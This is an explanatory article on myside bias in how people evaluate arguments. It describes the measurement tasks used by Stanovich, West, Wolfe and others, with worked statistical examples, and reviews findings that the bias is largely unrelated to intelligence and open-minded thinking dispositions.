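# Myside bias in argument evaluation and its weak link to cognitive ability

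## What myside bias is and why its independence from intelligence was a surprise

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce evidence or test a claim in a way that favours one's existing opinion. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s and have found it in highly educated people as well as everyone else. It is unusual among known reasoning errors because intelligence barely predicts how strongly a person will show it.

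The bias is easiest to see when two people on opposite sides of an issue judge the same piece of writing. Suppose a student writes a paragraph giving four reasons against abortion. A reader who thinks abortion should be legal gives it a C, and one who thinks it should be illegal gives it a B+. Both were asked to grade only the reasoning, which can be good or bad whether or not the reader agrees with the conclusion.

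The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used a task of this kind in a 2008 study, described in a catalogue entry titled *Myside bias*. Participants first respond to the statement "I believe that abortion should be legal in this country", which is placed among other questionnaire items. They then grade four paragraphs. One contains four arguments against abortion, one contains four arguments for it, and the other two each contain two arguments from each side. The researchers convert the grades to numbers and calculate a myside score by subtracting the grade a participant gave the one-sided paragraph opposing their view from the grade they gave the one supporting it. A positive score means that the participant graded their own side higher. A positive score from one reader is weak evidence of bias, since that paragraph may simply be better, but if readers on both sides favour their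 own paragraph, differences in quality cannot explain all of their scores.

Besides asking people to grade arguments, researchers ask them to write down arguments on an issue and count how many fall on each side. The usual sign of bias is a surplus of arguments for the writer's own position, but Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, object to using this measure for persuasive essays, whose purpose is to advance a position. They count an essay as biased only if it leaves out the other side altogether. In earlier work they had found that between half and two thirds of college students did this, while every *USA Today* editorial they examined, and 70 per cent of the newspaper's shorter "Opposing Opinion" pieces, mentioned the other side, typically to rebut it. What counts as bias therefore depends on the task, and findings about writing arguments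 do not automatically apply to grading them.

Myside bias is a form of confirmation bias, which is any tendency to look for, interpret or remember evidence in a way that supports what one already thinks, even about something trivial. A mechanic who suspects the battery and tests only the battery shows confirmation bias, although he has no stake in the battery being at fault. Myside bias concerns opinions that people hold as their own and want to be right about. Some psychologists treat the two terms as synonyms, and others use "confirmation bias" only for the testing of hypotheses. Belief bias is different from both and involves a conflict between factual knowledge and logic. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) gives the example of inferring that roses are living things from the premises that all living things need water and that roses need water.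 The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises.

### Ability and disposition

Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests measure. Test scores depend on capacities such as perceptual speed, working memory capacity and how efficiently a person retrieves what they know. Researchers who have no time for a full intelligence test use substitutes such as scores on the SAT (the American college admissions test), vocabulary tests and short reasoning tests.

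A thinking disposition is a habit of forming beliefs in a certain way, such as gathering information before making up one's mind or matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. Ability is roughly what people can do when a task demands it, whereas dispositions are what they tend to do unprompted. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, illustrate the difference with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people answer 10 pence, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. When the psychologist Shane Frederick gave the puzzle to students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, large numbers gave the wrong answer without stopping to check, although they could all do the sum.

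The disposition that matters most for myside bias is actively open-minded thinking (AOT), a term coined by the psychologist Jonathan Baron. It means looking for and weighing evidence against one's own view, considering alternatives, and waiting for the evidence before reaching a conclusion. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In the 13-item version that Stanovich and Toplak recommend, respondents rate their agreement on a six-point scale with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions". Agreeing with some other items, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", lowers the score. The questionnaire measures what people endorse as good thinking, which may differ from how they think about issues they care strongly about.

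### What a correlation of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 means

Nearly every finding about ability and bias is reported as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measurements move together across a group of people. A correlation of 1 means they rise in perfect step, −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If intelligence protected people from myside bias, people with higher ability would show less bias, so the correlation would be negative. The stronger the protection, the closer the correlation would be to −1.

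Small correlations are easier to grasp as counts of people. Among people who score above the median on an ability test, some share will also score above the median on a second measure. If both measures follow the usual bell curve and correlate at r, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. With r = 0 it is 50 in 100. With r = 0.1 it is about 53 in 100, a difference no one would notice without a large sample. With r = 0.3 it is about 60 in 100, which is enough to matter when choosing among many people, although predictions about any one of them would often be wrong. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which is 1 per cent for r = 0.1 and 9 per cent for r = 0.3.

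A near-zero correlation between myside bias and intelligence does not show how large the bias is on average. The correlation will still be near zero if the members of a group strongly favour their own side, as long as the more intelligent members do so about as much as the rest.

### From Perkins to Stanovich, West and Toplak

David Perkins, an education researcher at Harvard, wanted to know how well people reason about everyday questions outside logic and mathematics. In work published in 1985, he and his colleagues collected arguments on current issues from people at every stage from the first year of high school to the fourth year of graduate school. Over three years of education, students added only about a tenth of one line of argument per year. They also tended to neglect the side they disagreed with, even though the researchers had pressed them to be thorough.

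Perkins followed this with twelve experiments for the US National Institute of Education. He finished the report in 1986, but it was published only decades later, in *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019). Baron, who wrote the editor's note, thought the report might contain the first use of the term "myside bias". Typically, a student gave a snap yes-or-no judgment on an issue such as a freeze on nuclear weapons, then wrote down every consideration that came to mind. Two judges independently counted the arguments on each side, and the student also took a short written intelligence test.

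Among 99 college, graduate and law students, test scores correlated at .37 with the number of arguments students gave for their own side and at −.08 with the number they gave for the other side. Students with higher scores thus gave more arguments, but the additional ones supported their own side. Perkins concluded that they were using their intelligence to defend a position rather than to explore the issue. However, a sample of 36 high school students showed neither correlation clearly, and Perkins said he had no explanation. His result also concerns writing arguments, where quick thinkers can produce more of them, and doesn't show what happens when people grade arguments that somebody else wrote.

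One of his smaller experiments, with 20 high school students, bears on the difference between ability and disposition. On their own, the students gave an average of fewer than one argument for the other side. After an interviewer used general prompts that were not specific to the issue, they came up with nearly five more. They could have thought of these arguments, or at least worked them out, but had not looked for them.

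In books published in 1985 and 1988, Baron argued that good thinking consists largely in searching fairly for evidence and alternatives. He called the disposition to do so actively open-minded thinking (AOT). He also suspected that people hold mistaken standards of what good thinking looks like. In *Myside bias in thinking about abortion* (1995), he had college students evaluate notes that hypothetical students had made for a class discussion on the morality of early abortion. Most rated the arguments more highly when they were all on one side, even if it was the side they opposed. This preference is separate from myside bias, since it can favor the opposing side. It may explain part of the neglect of counterarguments that Perkins saw, because students who think that counterarguments spoil an essay will leave them out whatever their own opinion.

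From the 1990s, Stanovich and West, later joined by Maggie Toplak, tested these ideas by studying differences between individuals. They built their first AOT questionnaire in 1997 and gave it, along with measures of ability, to people who also completed tasks designed to provoke biased reasoning. In a short 2013 review, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, they reported that the size of myside bias "shows very little relation to intelligence" across a wide variety of tasks.

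### Why the result was unexpected

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as puzzles and mental arithmetic. Charles Spearman, who first reported the pattern, attributed it to a single general factor of intelligence. Stanovich and West remark that mental processes independent of this factor are rare. Many reasoning tasks fit the pattern too. Stanovich and West put the correlations between intelligence and a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly .20 to .35, which in the terms used above means that 56 to 61 of every 100 people in the upper half on intelligence are also in the upper half on the task. For myside bias, they describe the relation as virtually absent. In the same article, they note that several other classic errors, such as being swayed by the way a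 choice is worded, are also largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. Their samples were mostly university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population.

Education gave another reason to expect a link. Teachers of critical thinking want students to set their opinions aside while they weigh a case, and one would expect the ablest students to do this best. Perkins described the hope that schooling would teach students to treat claims evenhandedly, but his own data went against it. A high school debate class, which trains students to argue either side, raised the number of arguments they gave for their own position by about one over two semesters but did not increase the number they gave for the other side. A four-week course that he and his colleagues designed, with exercises in finding reasons against one's own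 view, roughly doubled the number of opposing arguments, from 1.2 to 2.3. Evenhandedness improved when it was taught directly, but not as a by-product of intelligence or practice in arguing.

It was even more surprising that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) failed to predict myside bias. Intelligence might make no difference because it helps people defend their views as much as question them. AOT's failure is harder to explain, since AOT is defined as the willingness to weigh evidence against one's own views. Stanovich and Toplak report that people with higher AOT scores do better on almost every other reasoning task they have tried, but are no more likely to avoid myside bias. They call this an embarrassment to the view that avoiding the bias is the core of AOT.

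These findings don't mean that able or open-minded people are poor judges of arguments. In their early studies, Stanovich and his colleagues found that scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated moderately with skill at evaluating arguments, even after controlling for cognitive ability. The apparent conflict disappears when we separate two measures that can be calculated from the same ratings. Sensitivity to argument quality is how much higher a person rates strong arguments than weak ones, whichever side the arguments take. The myside score is how much higher the person rates arguments for their own side than equally strong arguments for the other.

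A reader using a ten-point scale might give a strong argument 7 and a weak one 4 when they support the reader's own side, but 5 and 2 when they support the other side. This reader rates strong arguments three points above weak ones on both sides, and adds two points when an argument supports their own side. A second reader who gives every argument a 4 has a myside score of zero but does not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

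## How argument evaluation tasks separate argument strength from prior opinion

To calculate both measures, a researcher needs to know a person's opinion on the conclusion of each argument they rate and how strong the argument is. The researcher can ask for the opinion but has to determine strength less directly, and the main tasks differ mostly in how they do this.

### The Argument Evaluation Test

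Stanovich and West published the Argument Evaluation Test in 1997. Participants first state how far they agree with a series of positions, most of them on public issues. They then read 23 items. In each one, a fictional person called Dale states one of these positions as a belief and gives a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. Participants rate only the reply, as very weak, weak, strong or very strong, which are scored 1 to 4.

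In a thread called *How to test rationality?*, users of an online philosophy forum reproduced one item in full. Dale believes that the government should continue developing a fuel-efficient jet engine because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. The critic objects that completing the project will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that the government has already invested $4 billion and would be foolish to waste it. Participants have to accept the figures as correct and judge only how well the reply answers the objection. The reply is weak because the $4 billion is gone whether or not the project continues, and finishing the engine would cost more than it saves.

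Stanovich and West wrote replies of varying strength by intuition, then asked eight experts to rate them. They used the median rating as the strength of each reply. For Dale's reply about the engine, it was 1.5, halfway between "very weak" and "weak". The 1997 paper, as quoted in the thread, reports results for an illustrative item that also had a median of 1.5. Participants rated that reply 1.93 on average, and their average agreement with Dale's position was 2.64, which Stanovich and West describe as neutral.

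The next step is a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each of several things contributes to an outcome when all of them vary at once. The outcome is one person's rating of each reply, and the two possible contributors are the experts' median and the person's own opinion:

R = a + q·S + p·B + e

R is the person's rating of a reply, S is the experts' median for that reply, and B is how far the person agreed with Dale's position beforehand. The constant a reflects how generous the person's ratings are in general, and e is what the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The researcher fits the equation separately for each participant, choosing the a, q and p that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the 23 actual ones. The weight q measures how closely the participant's ratings follow the strength of the replies, and the weight p measures how closely they follow the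 participant's prior opinion.

Suppose opinions also run from 1 to 4, and one participant has a = 0.5, q = 0.6 and p = 0.2. The engine reply has a strength of 1.5. If this participant agrees completely with Dale about the engine, the equation predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.2. If the participant disagrees completely, it predicts 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.6. The reply is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.6 comes from opinion alone.

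Stanovich and West report the two weights as standardised weights, called beta weights. A beta weight of .3 for strength means that a person's rating rises by .3 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely their ratings spread) when the strength of the reply rises by one standard deviation and their opinion stays the same. Standardising lets readers compare the weights for strength and opinion, which would otherwise be in different units.

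With the regression, researchers don't have to write pairs of equally strong arguments for opposite sides. Dale always defends his own position, so whether a reply is on the participant's side depends on the participant's opinion. One person may agree with Dale on fifteen items and another on six. But if Dale's good replies happen to be mostly for positions a participant likes, it is hard to tell whether that participant's high ratings come from the quality of the replies or from agreement with them. Even without this overlap, both regression weights are rough estimates, because each person gives only 23 ratings.

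### Grading paragraphs about abortion

In their 2008 paragraph-grading task, Stanovich and West tried to hold argument strength constant. They told participants that students had thought aloud about abortion and were supposed to reason as a good thinker would when trying to form an opinion. Participants then graded the students' thinking. Experts had judged the arguments for and against abortion to be about equal in quality and strength, so participants who set their own opinions aside should have given roughly the same grade to the paragraph arguing only for abortion and the one arguing only against it.

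The entry on *Myside bias* also lists the grades for the two balanced paragraphs, which the myside score leaves out. Researchers can use these grades to measure whether a person prefers one-sided reasoning regardless of which side it takes. A natural measure is the average grade of the two one-sided paragraphs minus the average grade of the two balanced ones.

An opponent of abortion might give 8 out of 10 to the paragraph with four arguments against abortion, 6 to the paragraph with four arguments for it, and 5 and 6 to the two balanced paragraphs. The myside score is 8 − 6 = 2. The preference for one-sided arguments is the average one-sided grade minus the average balanced grade, or 7 − 5.5 = 1.5. A person can therefore prefer one-sided arguments without favouring their own side. Someone who gave 7 to both one-sided paragraphs and 5 to both balanced ones would have a myside score of 0 and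 a one-sided preference of 2.

Stanovich and West found both tendencies in three experiments with more than 1,200 participants in total, and paragraphs about lowering the drinking age gave results similar to those about abortion. They regard the preference for one-sided arguments as a failure of critical thinking, in line with Baron's earlier work. That interpretation depends on the instructions. If the students were trying to form an opinion, those who considered only one side did a poor job. But participants may have graded the paragraphs as pieces of writing, and four reasons for a conclusion can make a more coherent paragraph than two for it and two against it, especially if the writer doesn't weigh them. Wolfe and Britt had a similar worry about persuasive essays.

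Because the paragraphs are meant to be equally strong, the task doesn't measure sensitivity to argument quality. A participant who can't tell good reasoning from bad may give the same grades as one who can but sees no difference in quality between these paragraphs.

### Two raters with the same myside score

To measure sensitivity as well, the researcher needs strong and weak arguments on both sides. Take two raters who each grade four arguments out of ten:

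| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Own side, strong argument | 9 | 7 |
| Own side, weak argument | 5 | 6 |
| Other side, strong argument | 7 | 5 |
| Other side, weak argument | 3 | 4 |
| Myside score | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to argument quality | 4 | 1 |

Rater A gives arguments for their own side an average rating of 7 and arguments for the other side an average of 5. Rater B's averages are 6.5 and 4.5, so both have a myside score of 2. But A gives strong arguments an average of 8 and weak ones an average of 4, whereas B's averages are 6 and 5.

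The difference matters most when a rater compares a strong argument for the other side with a weak one for their own. A grades the strong opposing argument 7 and the weak friendly one 5, while B grades them 5 and 6. When grades follow this additive pattern, the strong opposing argument's grade minus the weak friendly one's equals the rater's sensitivity minus their myside score, which is 4 − 2 = 2 for A and 1 − 2 = −1 for B. A rater whose myside score is larger than their sensitivity will therefore grade the weak friendly argument higher.

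A and B are equally biased according to the difference score, but B is twice as biased according to the standardised regression weights (beta weights). In a regression on these grades, with strong coded as one step above weak and own side as one step above other side, A's beta weights are about .89 for strength and .45 for opinion, and B's are about .45 for strength and .89 for opinion. Standardising divides each person's weights by the spread of their own grades. B's grades are bunched between 4 and 7, so two points of favouritism make up a much larger part of B's grading than of A's.

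The difference score measures how many points a rater adds for agreement, while the beta weight measures how much of the pattern in the rater's grades follows opinion. Both are valid, but a comparison between people can come out differently depending on which one a researcher uses. For example, someone who spreads their grades widely will tend to have a smaller beta weight for opinion even if they favour their own side by as many points as everyone else.

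*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025, *Cognition*) reports three experiments in which participants rated political arguments of varying quality. Agreement with the claim affected ratings roughly three times as much as argument quality did, so on average these participants resembled B more than A. But the ratio partly reflects the materials. If the weak arguments had been even weaker, the effect of quality would have grown and the ratio would have shrunk, without any change in the participants. The finding shows that opinion can outweigh quality for the kind of arguments people meet in politics, but it does not establish a fixed ratio between the two.

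### Judging whether a reason supports a claim

Researchers can also separate the two influences by replacing the grade with a yes-or-no decision. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, first asked students whether they believed that spanking is effective and that television violence causes real violence. Later the students read one-sentence arguments, each made up of a claim and a reason, and judged them "acceptable" or "flawed". An argument counted as sound if the reason was relevant to the claim and supported it. One unsound argument was that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

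Wolfe and Kurby scored the answers with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists developed for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone was played. It takes two proportions from each participant. The hit rate is the share of sound arguments the person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of unsound arguments the person accepts. Each proportion is converted to its position on a bell curve, written Z, so that .5 becomes 0, .8 becomes about 0.84 and .4 becomes about −0.25. Two formulas then give

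d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

C = −[Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The first quantity, d′, measures how well a person can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and a value of zero means they are guessing. C measures how strict they are. It is zero for a person who accepts half of all arguments, negative for one who accepts more and positive for one who accepts fewer.

In an illustration by Wolfe and Kurby, one person accepts 80 per cent of sound arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones, which gives d′ = 1.09 and C = −.29. Another accepts 60 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of unsound ones, which gives the same d′ but a C of .29. The two are equally good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, but the first is lenient and the second strict. If a single reader behaved like the lenient person when a claim matched their beliefs and like the strict person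 when it did not, they would accept 60 per cent of the arguments for their own side and 40 per cent of those for the other, given equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments. They would still tell sound arguments from unsound ones equally well on both sides.

In the first experiment, the students' beliefs did not predict how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones, but they were more inclined to call an argument flawed when they disbelieved its claim. Two further experiments gave the same result. Agreement seems to have made the students more willing to accept arguments in general, without making them worse at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Wolfe and Kurby had also considered whether people read opposing arguments more critically and so become better at finding their flaws. Their results did not support this, at least for single sentences about spanking and television.

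Wolfe and Kurby distinguish soundness in this narrow sense from the "strength" or "quality" that participants rate in most other tasks. A judgment of strength may depend on whether the reason is plausible and whether the writer has dealt with counterarguments, and a person's existing beliefs clearly bear on both. Asking only whether a reason supports a claim gives those beliefs less influence, but the students still favoured their own side.

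### Comparing arguments for and against

Researchers can also have people rate arguments for and against the same measure, then compare the ratings of supporters and opponents. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge did this in 2006 for affirmative action and gun control, and both sides rated the arguments that matched their attitude as stronger. In an earlier experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated whichever study supported their view as more convincing and more valid.

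When people state their opinion just before they rate the arguments, they might conclude that the researcher wants their opinion to count. According to Hedrih, the second experiment in the *Cognition* study tested this by having half of the participants give their opinions first and the other half rate the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference to the ratings, and the main result from the first experiment held up. That removes one possible artefact, although people with long-held views on gun control presumably have those views in mind whichever task comes first.

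The usual analysis sorts people into supporters and opponents, and arguments into pro and con. Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress (2016), in *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias*, object that both are matters of degree. Someone can be mildly or strongly in favour, and an argument can take a moderate or extreme position. They therefore used growth curve modelling, which researchers normally use to track how individuals change over time. In place of time, they ordered the arguments from the most extreme con to the most extreme pro, and each person has a line showing how their ratings change across that order. The line can bend once, in the middle, so its slope can differ between the con and pro arguments.

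Four studies with 349 participants in total covered two topics, massive open online courses (MOOCs) and learning with mobile devices. Each topic had one sample of visitors to a German website on digital teaching and one sample made up mostly of students. Participants could read and rate six short arguments, three on each side, from 1 ("not at all convincing") to 6 ("very convincing"). Afterwards, they answered questions about their own attitude. A panel of experts had already placed each argument on a scale from con to pro.

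The model's measure of bias is the effect of a person's attitude on their rating of a given argument:

bias = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂

For con arguments, x₁ is the distance from the most extreme con argument, and for pro arguments it stays at the value for the mildest con argument. x₂ is zero for con arguments and, for pro arguments, is the distance beyond the mildest con argument. For the MOOC arguments, x₁ was 0, 0.48 and 1.31 for the three con arguments and 1.31 for all the pro arguments, while x₂ was 1.40, 1.69 and 2.12 for the three pro arguments. The values of b are estimated from the ratings. If b₀ were −0.10, b₁ 0.05 and b₂ 0.30 (invented figures), the bias for the most extreme pro argument would be −0.10 + 0.07 + 0.64, or about 0.6, so a person one point more favourable to online courses would rate that argument about 0.6 points higher. For the con arguments the bias should be negative,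 since people who favour online courses ought to rate them lower.

Jirschitzka and his colleagues found the expected bias for every pro argument in all four studies, with supporters and opponents disagreeing about how good the arguments were. The two groups often agreed about the con arguments. Attitude had a reliable effect on ratings of the most extreme con argument in only one study, the middle one in two studies, and the mildest in none.

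If this asymmetry is real, a myside score doesn't show whether people marked up arguments they liked or marked down arguments they disliked. Suppose supporters and opponents both rate a con argument 4, but supporters rate the matching pro argument 5 and opponents rate it 3. Both groups have a myside score of 1, but supporters got it by marking the pro argument up and opponents by marking it down. Neither group showed any bias about the con argument.

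The evidence for the asymmetry is only suggestive. A model with two slopes fitted better than one with a single slope in three of the four studies, according to a standard index that penalises complexity. On mobile learning, its advantage was 9.2 points in one sample and 5.2 in the other. On MOOCs, it was only 1.4 points in one sample, and in the other the simpler model was ahead by 2.9. Jirschitzka and his colleagues also conclude that the bias grows as pro arguments become more extreme, which is less certain than the bias itself. In their model, the second slope starts at the mildest con argument, so it covers the jump from con to pro as well as the differences among the pro arguments. For mobile learning, that jump accounts for 1.92 of the 2.58 points. The slope will therefore rise if people merely treat pro arguments differently from con arguments, even if all three pro arguments provoke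 equal bias.

The topics may matter too. Average attitudes to MOOCs were close to the middle of the scale, and few people see online teaching as central to their identity. Taber and Lodge found favouritism among both supporters and opponents on two heated political issues, though their comparison of the two sides would not have shown whether favouritism was stronger for one kind of argument.

### Who decides which arguments are strong

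Every measure of sensitivity to argument strength needs an answer key, and in most of these tasks the key comes from people's judgments. The Argument Evaluation Test uses ratings from eight experts. The participants in *How to test rationality?* are not specialists, but they raise some good objections. They point out that certain replies in the test have a median expert rating of 2.5. With eight whole-number ratings, that can happen only if four experts chose "weak" or "very weak" and the other four chose "strong" or "very strong". The regression treats such a reply as an argument of middling strength, although the scale had no middle rating and the experts were evenly split on whether the reply was weak or strong.

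Even the jet engine item is open to dispute. A median of 1.5 means that four experts rated Dale's reply "very weak" and four rated it higher. The user who started the thread thinks the higher ratings are mistakes, because the reply is a textbook case of the sunk cost fallacy (treating money already spent as a reason to spend more). Others partly defend the reply, for instance because a project that has already cost $4 billion may be nearly finished. The same user complains about the different medians, 1 and 2, for two items in which Dale makes what looks like the same reply, that people will break the law anyway. A participant could defensibly rate both replies the same, and would then depart from the key on at least one of them.

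Further thought might settle these disagreements about cost and consequences, but moral issues are harder. One item is about capital punishment, and according to a participant in the thread, Dale replies that murderers get what they deserve. Someone who believes that justice requires punishment in proportion to the crime will see this as a serious answer to a critic, while someone who thinks that punishment is justified only by its effects will think it misses the point. The two could agree on every fact and every rule of logic and still rate the reply differently. Restricting the question to relevance, as Wolfe and Kurby do, helps with the argument about males in violent programmes, but not here, because the two people disagree about whether desert is relevant.

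The experts' own opinions can influence the key. The regression partly protects against this by controlling for each participant's opinion, but it relies on a single answer about each position, which may miss much of what a person believes. Two people can both oppose capital punishment, for example, one because innocent people might be executed and the other because they reject retribution altogether. As a result, participants who share the experts' broader moral outlook may appear more sensitive to argument quality than they are, and participants with a different outlook may appear less sensitive than they are.

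Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping only the arguments on which experts agree. Jirschitzka and colleagues had seven experts rate 37 arguments about MOOCs and nine experts rate 24 arguments about mobile learning. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was .68 for MOOCs and .64 for mobile learning. The researchers then selected six arguments per topic that had relatively high agreement and were roughly equal in persuasiveness. This makes the key more dependable, but it also removes the arguments that people dispute most, which may be the ones that matter on a moral issue.

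Errors in the experts' ratings affect the myside score less than they affect sensitivity, provided that the participants include people from both sides. Suppose the experts rated two paragraphs on abortion as equally strong, but the one in favour of abortion rights is really one grade better, and everyone favours their own side by two grades. Supporters will have an average myside score of 3 and opponents an average of 1. Averaging the two groups gives 2, the correct figure, because the experts' error raises one group's average and lowers the other's by the same amount. The individual scores remain distorted, so a supporter would look three times as biased as an equally biased opponent.

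Sensitivity to argument quality has no similar protection. Switching which arguments count as strong would change Rater A's sensitivity from 4 to −4, and having opinions on both sides in the sample would not cancel out that change. On a moral issue, a low sensitivity score may mean that someone judges arguments poorly, or that they judge them well but start from different moral premises than the experts did.

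## What studies found about intelligence and thinking dispositions

Most studies have found that people who score higher on ability tests favour their own side about as much as people who score lower, whether the task was writing arguments, grading them, criticising experiments or giving opinions on public policy. Scores on questionnaires about thinking habits have rarely predicted the bias either, although that evidence is less consistent.

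### Ability and the size of the bias

Perkins had found that brighter students wrote more arguments for their own side but not for the other. For years hardly anyone followed this up. Then, in papers published between 1997 and 2005, Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues gave participants descriptions of invented, flawed experiments. Some had conclusions that matched the participant's opinion, and others had conclusions that went against it. The researchers scored how well participants reasoned when they criticised the flaws.

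Participants with higher verbal ability reasoned better about experiments, whether they liked the conclusions or not. Participants in general were harsher on experiments whose conclusions they disliked, and the size of that difference did not correlate with verbal ability. As an example with invented figures, suppose more able students score 8 out of 10 when they criticise an unwelcome experiment and 6 when they criticise a welcome one, while less able students score 5 and 3. The more able students score three points higher on both experiments, but the difference between the two experiments is two points for each group.

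Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, used Perkins's method, asking 112 undergraduates to write arguments for and against their own position on three issues. These included whether people should be allowed to sell their organs and whether students should pay the full cost of their university education, which the researchers put at $12,000 a year when students were paying about $3,500. Students wrote more arguments for their own side than against it on all three issues, and cognitive ability did not predict the size of the imbalance.

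Students further into their degree did show less myside bias, even after Toplak and Stanovich controlled for cognitive ability and age. University may teach people to think of opposing arguments. But the researchers compared students in different years instead of following the same students over time, so the difference might also come from who stays to the final year. Controlling for ability rules out the simplest version of that explanation, in which less able students are more biased and more likely to leave.

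In a 2005 study by Walter Sá, Stanovich and two colleagues, participants explained what they thought caused a social problem, such as released prisoners committing new crimes, and then gave evidence for and against their own theory. The researchers sorted the evidence by type, for example by how well it supported a claim about cause and effect. People of high and low intelligence offered very similar mixtures of these types.

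Participants in all of these studies had to produce arguments or criticisms. The paragraph-grading experiments that Stanovich and West published in 2008 come closer to judging other people's arguments. Participants with higher ability favoured the paragraph on their own side as much as other participants did, and they were just as likely to prefer one-sided paragraphs to balanced ones. Both tendencies varied considerably among participants, so there was variation that ability could have explained, although some of it may have been noise.

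### Bias without a task that gives it away

People who grade arguments for and against their own view may guess that the researcher is interested in fairness. Stanovich and West therefore ran two experiments, published in 2007, in which nothing hinted that participants should set their own perspective aside. They recorded the sex, smoking status, alcohol consumption and religiousness of 1,484 university students, then asked them to judge a disputed factual claim related to each. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke damages health, and heavier drinkers were less likely to acknowledge the health risks of alcohol.

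In this design nobody has a myside score of their own, because a person either smokes or doesn't. The bias is the gap between the two groups' average answers, and the researcher asks whether that gap narrows as ability rises. This can be written as a regression:

R = a + b·G + c·A + d·(G × A) + e

Suppose students rate how much they agree that second-hand smoke is harmful, and smokers of average cognitive ability score one point lower than non-smokers of the same ability. If ability protected people from myside bias, this gap would shrink as ability rose. If it shrank by 0.3 points with each standard deviation of ability, it would be 0.7 points among students one standard deviation above the average and 1.3 points among those one standard deviation below it.

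Across eight comparisons, Stanovich and West found very little evidence that the gap was smaller among students with higher cognitive ability. The gap was also fairly independent of thinking dispositions. It need not come from biased reasoning, since people who doubt that smoke is harmful may be more willing to take up smoking. That affects how we interpret the gap's size, but if intelligence helped people overcome the bias, we would still expect a smaller gap among the most intelligent.

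A single comparison of this kind can easily miss a moderate effect. If 740 students, about half of the total, were split evenly by smoking and by ability, the gap between smokers and non-smokers would have to differ between the two ability groups by about 0.3 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. With an average gap of half a standard deviation, that would mean about 0.65 in one group and 0.35 in the other. The real test was probably less sensitive, because smokers are usually a minority of students. The case for a weak link therefore depends on how many comparisons came out the same way.

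Stanovich and West also compared a higher-ability and a lower-ability group on 15 positions for which they had found a myside bias. For instance, people who had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 were more likely than John Kerry voters to think that invading Iraq had made the United States safer. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of the 15. Stanovich and West may mean that it was never smaller to a statistically reliable degree, because if ability made no difference, chance alone should make the bias slightly smaller in the higher-ability group about half the time. If the bias really was at least as large in that group all 15 times, higher ability may even go with slightly more bias on these positions.

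### The dangerous car

In another experiment from 2008, Stanovich and West told one group of participants that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They also told them that the department was considering a ban on its sale. Participants rated on a six-point scale whether the United States should ban the car and whether it should be allowed on American streets like other cars. A second group read that Germany was considering a ban on the Ford Explorer because it was eight times more likely to kill people in other cars. The German car was invented, and the figure came from real American statistics about the Explorer.

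| | German car in the US | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would not allow it on the streets like other cars | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could notice that they were treating the two countries differently. The gap was 27 percentage points on the first question and nearly 35 on the second, and it was just as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below.

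National loyalty may not explain the whole gap. The German car was unnamed, while many Americans know the Ford Explorer and may have ridden in one without incident. Participants may also have been reluctant to tell another country what to ban. These differences make it harder to say how much of the gap is myside bias, but they don't explain why intelligence had no effect on it.

The studies above come largely from a few research groups, and most of their participants were university students. Stanovich and West point out that several of the correlations were zero, not just low, which is surprising even in a group with a limited range of ability. However, *Individual Difference and Debiasing Strategies in Thinking Biases and Attitude Polarization* (Wang, 2013), a doctoral dissertation in marketing, reports that people who were better at logical reasoning showed fewer biases and produced better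 arguments. Wang treats logical reasoning as a trainable skill and measured it separately from general cognitive ability. The result is therefore compatible with a weak link between bias and intelligence, but it suggests that a narrower skill may help.

### Why abler people are still better judges of arguments

Results from the 1997 Argument Evaluation Test seem to contradict all this. People with higher cognitive ability gave ratings that followed the experts' ratings more closely. So did people with higher AOT scores, even when the researchers held cognitive ability constant.

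But this finding concerns only the weight for the strength of the replies, not the weight for the participant's own opinion. Suppose an abler participant has a weight of 0.6 for strength, a less able one has 0.3, and both have 0.2 for opinion. Between the weakest and strongest possible replies, which are three points apart on the experts' scale, the abler participant's rating rises by 1.8 points and the other's by 0.9. Moving from complete disagreement with Dale to complete agreement, also three points, raises either participant's rating by 0.6. The abler participant is therefore twice as sensitive to argument strength, but both are equally biased toward their own opinion.

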